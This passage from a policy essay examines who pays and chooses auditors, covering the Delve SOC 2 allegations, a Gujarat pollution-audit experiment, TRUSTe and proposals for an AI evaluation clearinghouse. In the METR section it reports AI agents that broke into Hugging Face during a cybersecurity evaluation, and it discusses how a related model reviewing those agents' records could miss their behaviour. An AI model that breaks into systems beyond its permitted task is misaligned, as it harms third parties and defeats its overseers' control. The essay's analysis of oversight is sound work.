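Device makers must also produce clinical evidence. Some of it is weak, as the American recalls suggest, but there is broad agreement that it should show what happens to patients. The equivalent for a hiring tool would be evidence that the people it selects do the job well, which suppliers rarely publish and the AI Act does not specifically require.

Incident reports eventually exposed PIP, after 13 years of audits had failed to. Doctors and manufacturers have a channel for reporting failures, so a regulator can see when one product fails more often than its competitors. The AI Act will also require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Reporting will work less well for hiring systems, because rejected applicants seldom learn that anything went wrong.

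Liability is the least settled part of the device regime. PIP's victims could at least sue a certifier that had money and insurance, but many of them waited more than ten years for an answer. The AI Act also requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but the supplier of a hiring tool assesses its own product and never needs a notified body. A new EU directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss. A patient whose fracture the software missed may be able to use it, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a CV-ranking product has suffered none of these harms and would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

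## Who pays the auditor: the Delve allegations and an experiment in India

A supplier that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the result. PIP chose and paid its certifier this way, and so do most companies that buy an AI certificate. In 2026, whistleblowers accused the compliance startup Delve of using this arrangement to sell hundreds of worthless audits. Nobody has proved this in court. However, an experiment in India has measured how much pollution auditors' honesty depends on who chooses them and how they are paid.

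### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. It sells software that prepares companies for security audits, including SOC 2, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls. Delve raised $32 million in 2025, when Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* reported that it had more than 500 customers.

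In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of those customers that a public spreadsheet had exposed their draft audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik confirmed the leak but assured customers that their reports were valid. In March 2026, a group of customers published *Delve*, an analysis of the drafts, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). They counted 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices and 492 the same grammatical mistake. Customers had apparently contributed little more than a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart.

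WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* describes the 493 reports as near-identical, but the count shows only that they shared a sentence. The evidence that they were near-identical comes from DeepDelver's comparisons of whole reports, especially the 259 "type 2" reports, which cover a full audit period. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all 259. Every one stated that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. If only 2% of companies lose a customer in a three-month audit period, the chance that none of 259 did is about 0.5%. All 259 also contained the phrase "because there no security incidents reported", which is missing a verb.

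Some drafts included the auditor's tests, results and final opinion while the spaces for the customer's description and signature were still blank. An auditor cannot honestly reach a conclusion about a system before the customer has described it.

DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied invented evidence. Customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, and Delve marked training and device checks as complete for employees who had done neither. Two connected audit firms handled more than 99% of customers over six months and, according to DeepDelver, signed whatever Delve sent them. The final reports DeepDelver examined differed from the drafts only in the auditor's digital signature. This is good evidence that the auditors did not write their own conclusions, but weaker evidence that they tested nothing, because records of any tests would be in their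 working papers.

According to another of the group's counts, cited in Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, 321 of 322 public "trust pages", where Delve's customers advertised their security, listed identical controls.

### Delve's reply and what followed

Delve called the allegations misleading. In a statement quoted by WeMoral, it said that "final reports and opinions are issued solely by independent, licensed auditors, not Delve". It described its templates as starting points for customers. In April, according to Infinity Compliance, Delve said that a malicious actor had posed as a customer and caused a breach. That may be true, but it would not explain why the drafts contained auditors' conclusions.

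On 4 April, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. Kaushik apologised publicly and promised customers free repeat audits from a new network of auditors. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve also said it had removed substandard audit firms. It has not accepted the allegations that it fabricated evidence or wrote the auditors' opinions for them.

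Delve was then named in one of the lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Delve had reportedly certified a software supplier involved in the case. Compliance Hub notes that another suit over the breach targets Mercor alone. WeMoral reports that a class action against Delve was filed in a Californian federal court on 21 April. These complaints are allegations, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on whether Delve faked audits. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also be liable.

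The accountants' institute AICPA had warned about "fast and easy" SOC reports in February, before DeepDelver's post. In May it issued an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not name Delve, explains that one file often does not reveal the problem. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, may select about five audits from different partners and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt them to each client, the audits do not conform to professional standards. Since June, the institute's staff have also been contacting the people leading upcoming reviews.

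Software could do this check well. DeepDelver found the repeated sentences with a text search, which takes hardly longer for 500 reports than for five.

### What the software did and what the auditors did

If the allegations are true, Delve used software to produce hundreds of reports quickly from one template, and needed little AI to do it. DeepDelver complains that most of the advertised connections to other software were forms for uploading screenshots, and that customers who wanted to do the work properly had to do it by hand.

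A company can properly use a template to describe its own controls, and a program that reads the settings directly from a company's servers gives an auditor better evidence than a screenshot. But a customer could not have turned invented board minutes into a SOC 2 report without an accounting firm's signature, and an auditor might have discovered the invention just by asking a director what the board discussed. Any failure of this kind therefore depended on the auditors at least as much as on the software.

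The low prices may help explain why an auditor would not ask questions. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 package and eventually paid $6,000 for the package, a second certification and a penetration test. When the group approached one of the audit firms directly, a director offered both audits for less than $2,000, which would not buy many hours of an experienced auditor's time.

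An auditor may also depend on the software company for work. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) identifies threats to independence when a software company refers a large share of an auditor's clients, sets the audit fee as part of a package, imposes deadlines or sits in on the auditor's discussions with the client. California's rule that a verification organisation's fee may not depend on the result would not remove this pressure, because an auditor whose findings displeased the software company could still lose future referrals. Under the AICPA's code, auditors should withdraw if they cannot reduce a significant threat enough, but they make that decision themselves and would lose the income by withdrawing.

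Buyers could put pressure on auditors by reading the reports. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that a supplier's actual practice can differ greatly from its report. In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large companies never looked at its report, while others asked for the penetration test and risk assessment behind it, and some of those sales fell through.

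### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits several times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help.

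They took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 for new rules, which lasted two years. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the selected plants:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.

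In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which includes dust and soot. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had chosen numbers that would pass. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant.

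The plants' pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Presumably they had found it cheaper to pay for a good report than to reduce their emissions, and could no longer buy one.

Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so the two groups should have been similar in every other way, including how much they polluted and how honest their managers were. The rules are therefore the best explanation for any later difference too large to be luck. Independent staff measured pollution in both groups, so the researchers did not have to rely on the auditors' reports. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, which means the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

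However, the experiment changed the assignment, the fee and the checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A reform that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less.

### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment applies most directly to requirements that a second person can measure. In some ways AI is easier to re-check than a factory. A chimney's emissions change from hour to hour, but a supplier can preserve the exact version of its CV-ranking model that the auditor tested. If the first auditor reported that the model orders 87% of pairs correctly and a second gets 79% on a similar sample, the difference needs to be explained.

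Re-checks work less well when a requirement calls for judgement, because a disagreement between two assessors then does not show that either gave in to the supplier. An overseer could still check facts, such as whether the first assessor interviewed the recruiters and tested the controls mentioned in the report.

The fall in pollution may be harder to reproduce than the more honest audit reports. Gujarat's regulator received every report and could punish or even close a plant. The supplier of a voluntarily certified product can keep a bad report private, as some clients of New York's bias auditors did. Honest reports give suppliers a reason to improve only if a regulator or a customer sees them and acts.

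### How a lenient seal attracts the wrong customers

Payment also affects which companies apply for a certificate. TRUSTe, founded as a non-profit in 1997, charged websites for a seal indicating that they met its privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with the seal to other popular sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. He found that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

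The sites with the seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it was not just because businesses were more likely than hobbyists to have the seal. His figures do not show that TRUSTe made any site worse, and about 95% of the sites it certified were fine. The seal concerned privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for a wider range of dangers. Edelman was also an adviser to SiteAdvisor. Still, a visitor who took the seal as a sign of safety would have been misled.

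Invented figures for hiring software show how this can happen. Suppose there are 1,000 suppliers, 900 careful and 100 careless, and a certificate costs $5,000. Most careful suppliers have satisfied customers who recommend them, so a certificate would bring them little extra business. Only 90 careful suppliers, all newcomers, would gain much from it, say $20,000 each. Careless suppliers have fewer recommendations, and 60 of them would also gain $20,000 each.

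If the certifier passes everyone, 150 suppliers buy the certificate and 60 of them, or 40%, are careless. Only 10% of the whole market is careless, so an employer would do better to choose a supplier at random than to choose a certified one. If the certifier instead passes only one careless applicant in ten, a careless supplier would pay $5,000 for an expected gain of $2,000. No careless suppliers apply, and all 90 certificates go to careful ones.

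A strict certifier therefore improves the pool of applicants before it examines anyone. But at least until buyers notice the difference in standards, a lenient certifier earns more, because it has 150 customers instead of 90.

Certifiers can also be lenient by neglecting surveillance. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified companies every year but had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. It also accused TRUSTe, which had become a for-profit company in 2008, of letting customers still describe it as a non-profit. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and said it had missed fewer than a tenth of the reviews due in that period.

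Software could have prevented this failure. A public register could show the date of each product's last assessment and automatically mark the certificate as expired after a year. But the certifier would have to want such a register, and it may not, because customers whose certificates expire might complain or leave.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

The most capable AI models have few potential auditors, and a developer can support one without paying it a fee. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided free. METR used a model from the same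 family as the agents that took part in the attack.

Free credits do not prove that METR was lenient. Its August report contained findings that OpenAI had good reason to dislike, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR could hardly have read the agents' records without AI, and waiting for a neutral sponsor would have delayed the inquiry. But an investigator that needs another $400,000 of credits for its next inquiry could lose them by offending the company that provides them. Readers cannot tell from one critical report whether this dependence will affect a later one.

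Using a related model also creates a technical problem. The model might overlook the same things the agents overlooked, or interpret their behaviour too charitably. Investigators can test for this by having people, or an unrelated model, reread a random sample of the records in which the first model found nothing. If 2% of those records contained something important, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such record. Using another company's model might require OpenAI to share confidential records with a competitor, so people may have to do the rereading.

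### Separating payment from choice

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an arrangement for AI similar to Gujarat's. The US government would create a clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, but they could not reward a friendly auditor with more work.

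Garcia and Siegel Singh write that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by developers or by firms the developers select. This is a slight overstatement, because government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert. But the same decisions could weaken a federal clearinghouse. A government that wanted to protect a favoured company could influence how auditors are accredited or assigned instead of influencing the audit itself.

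There are other ways to divide the roles, each with its own weakness.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certification | Supplier | Supplier | The assessor may fear losing a customer |
| Gujarat experiment | Chance | Central pool | It needs many competent auditors and a regulator that acts on reports |
| Proposed US clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Companies can stay out |
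| Public assessment, as at the FDA | Agency | Taxpayers and applicants' fees | The agency needs enough specialists |
| Buyers' assessment | Group of buyers | The same buyers | Rejected applicants and others outside the group have no say |

The EU has taken a step towards public assessment by appointing 60 independent experts in June 2026, as Stan reports. They can advise the authorities but cannot replace full-time assessors.

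An opt-in clearinghouse with lenient audits could become another TRUSTe. Even a strict one would have no authority over developers that did not join, unless Congress required membership.

The United States has considered a similar reform for credit ratings. In 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that the banks issuing them could no longer choose the agency likely to give the best rating. Congress required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan. Critics feared that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. A clearinghouse for AI could meet this objection by re-checking audits and assigning fewer to firms that had missed serious faults, much as the researchers in Gujarat linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

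Cost is a harder objection to answer. Judging by METR's credits, a single inquiry can cost $400,000, not counting the investigators' pay. If a pool funded ten inquiries a year at $1 million each and twenty developers split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000 a year, which a leading developer could easily afford but a startup might not. Fees in proportion to revenue would be fairer. For CV-ranking products, a pool could pay for a cheap standard test of every product and a full investigation of a few chosen at random.

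Random assignment also needs a long list of auditors. Suppose only five organisations can evaluate the most capable models. If two of them employ former staff of the developer and a third sells it other services, only two are left to choose from. The developer can predict fairly well which one it will get, and both may be busy. A pool could pay to train more assessors, but that takes years, and AI companies can offer the best of them much higher salaries. Until then, having a second team re-examine part of each audit may be more practical than a lottery, because that team can specialise in a few tests instead of repeating the whole investigation.

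Neither a lottery nor a pool gives the auditor access to a developer's records or models. A clearinghouse could have paid OpenAI the normal price for METR's credits, so that METR owed the company no favour, but OpenAI would still have held the agents' records and controlled which ones METR saw. Developers that join a pool should therefore have to agree in advance what an assigned auditor can see, including models not yet on sale and records of failed tests. If a developer can set new conditions after learning who its auditor is, it can make a strict auditor's work much harder than a lenient one's. Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets and users' data, but auditors could read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises.
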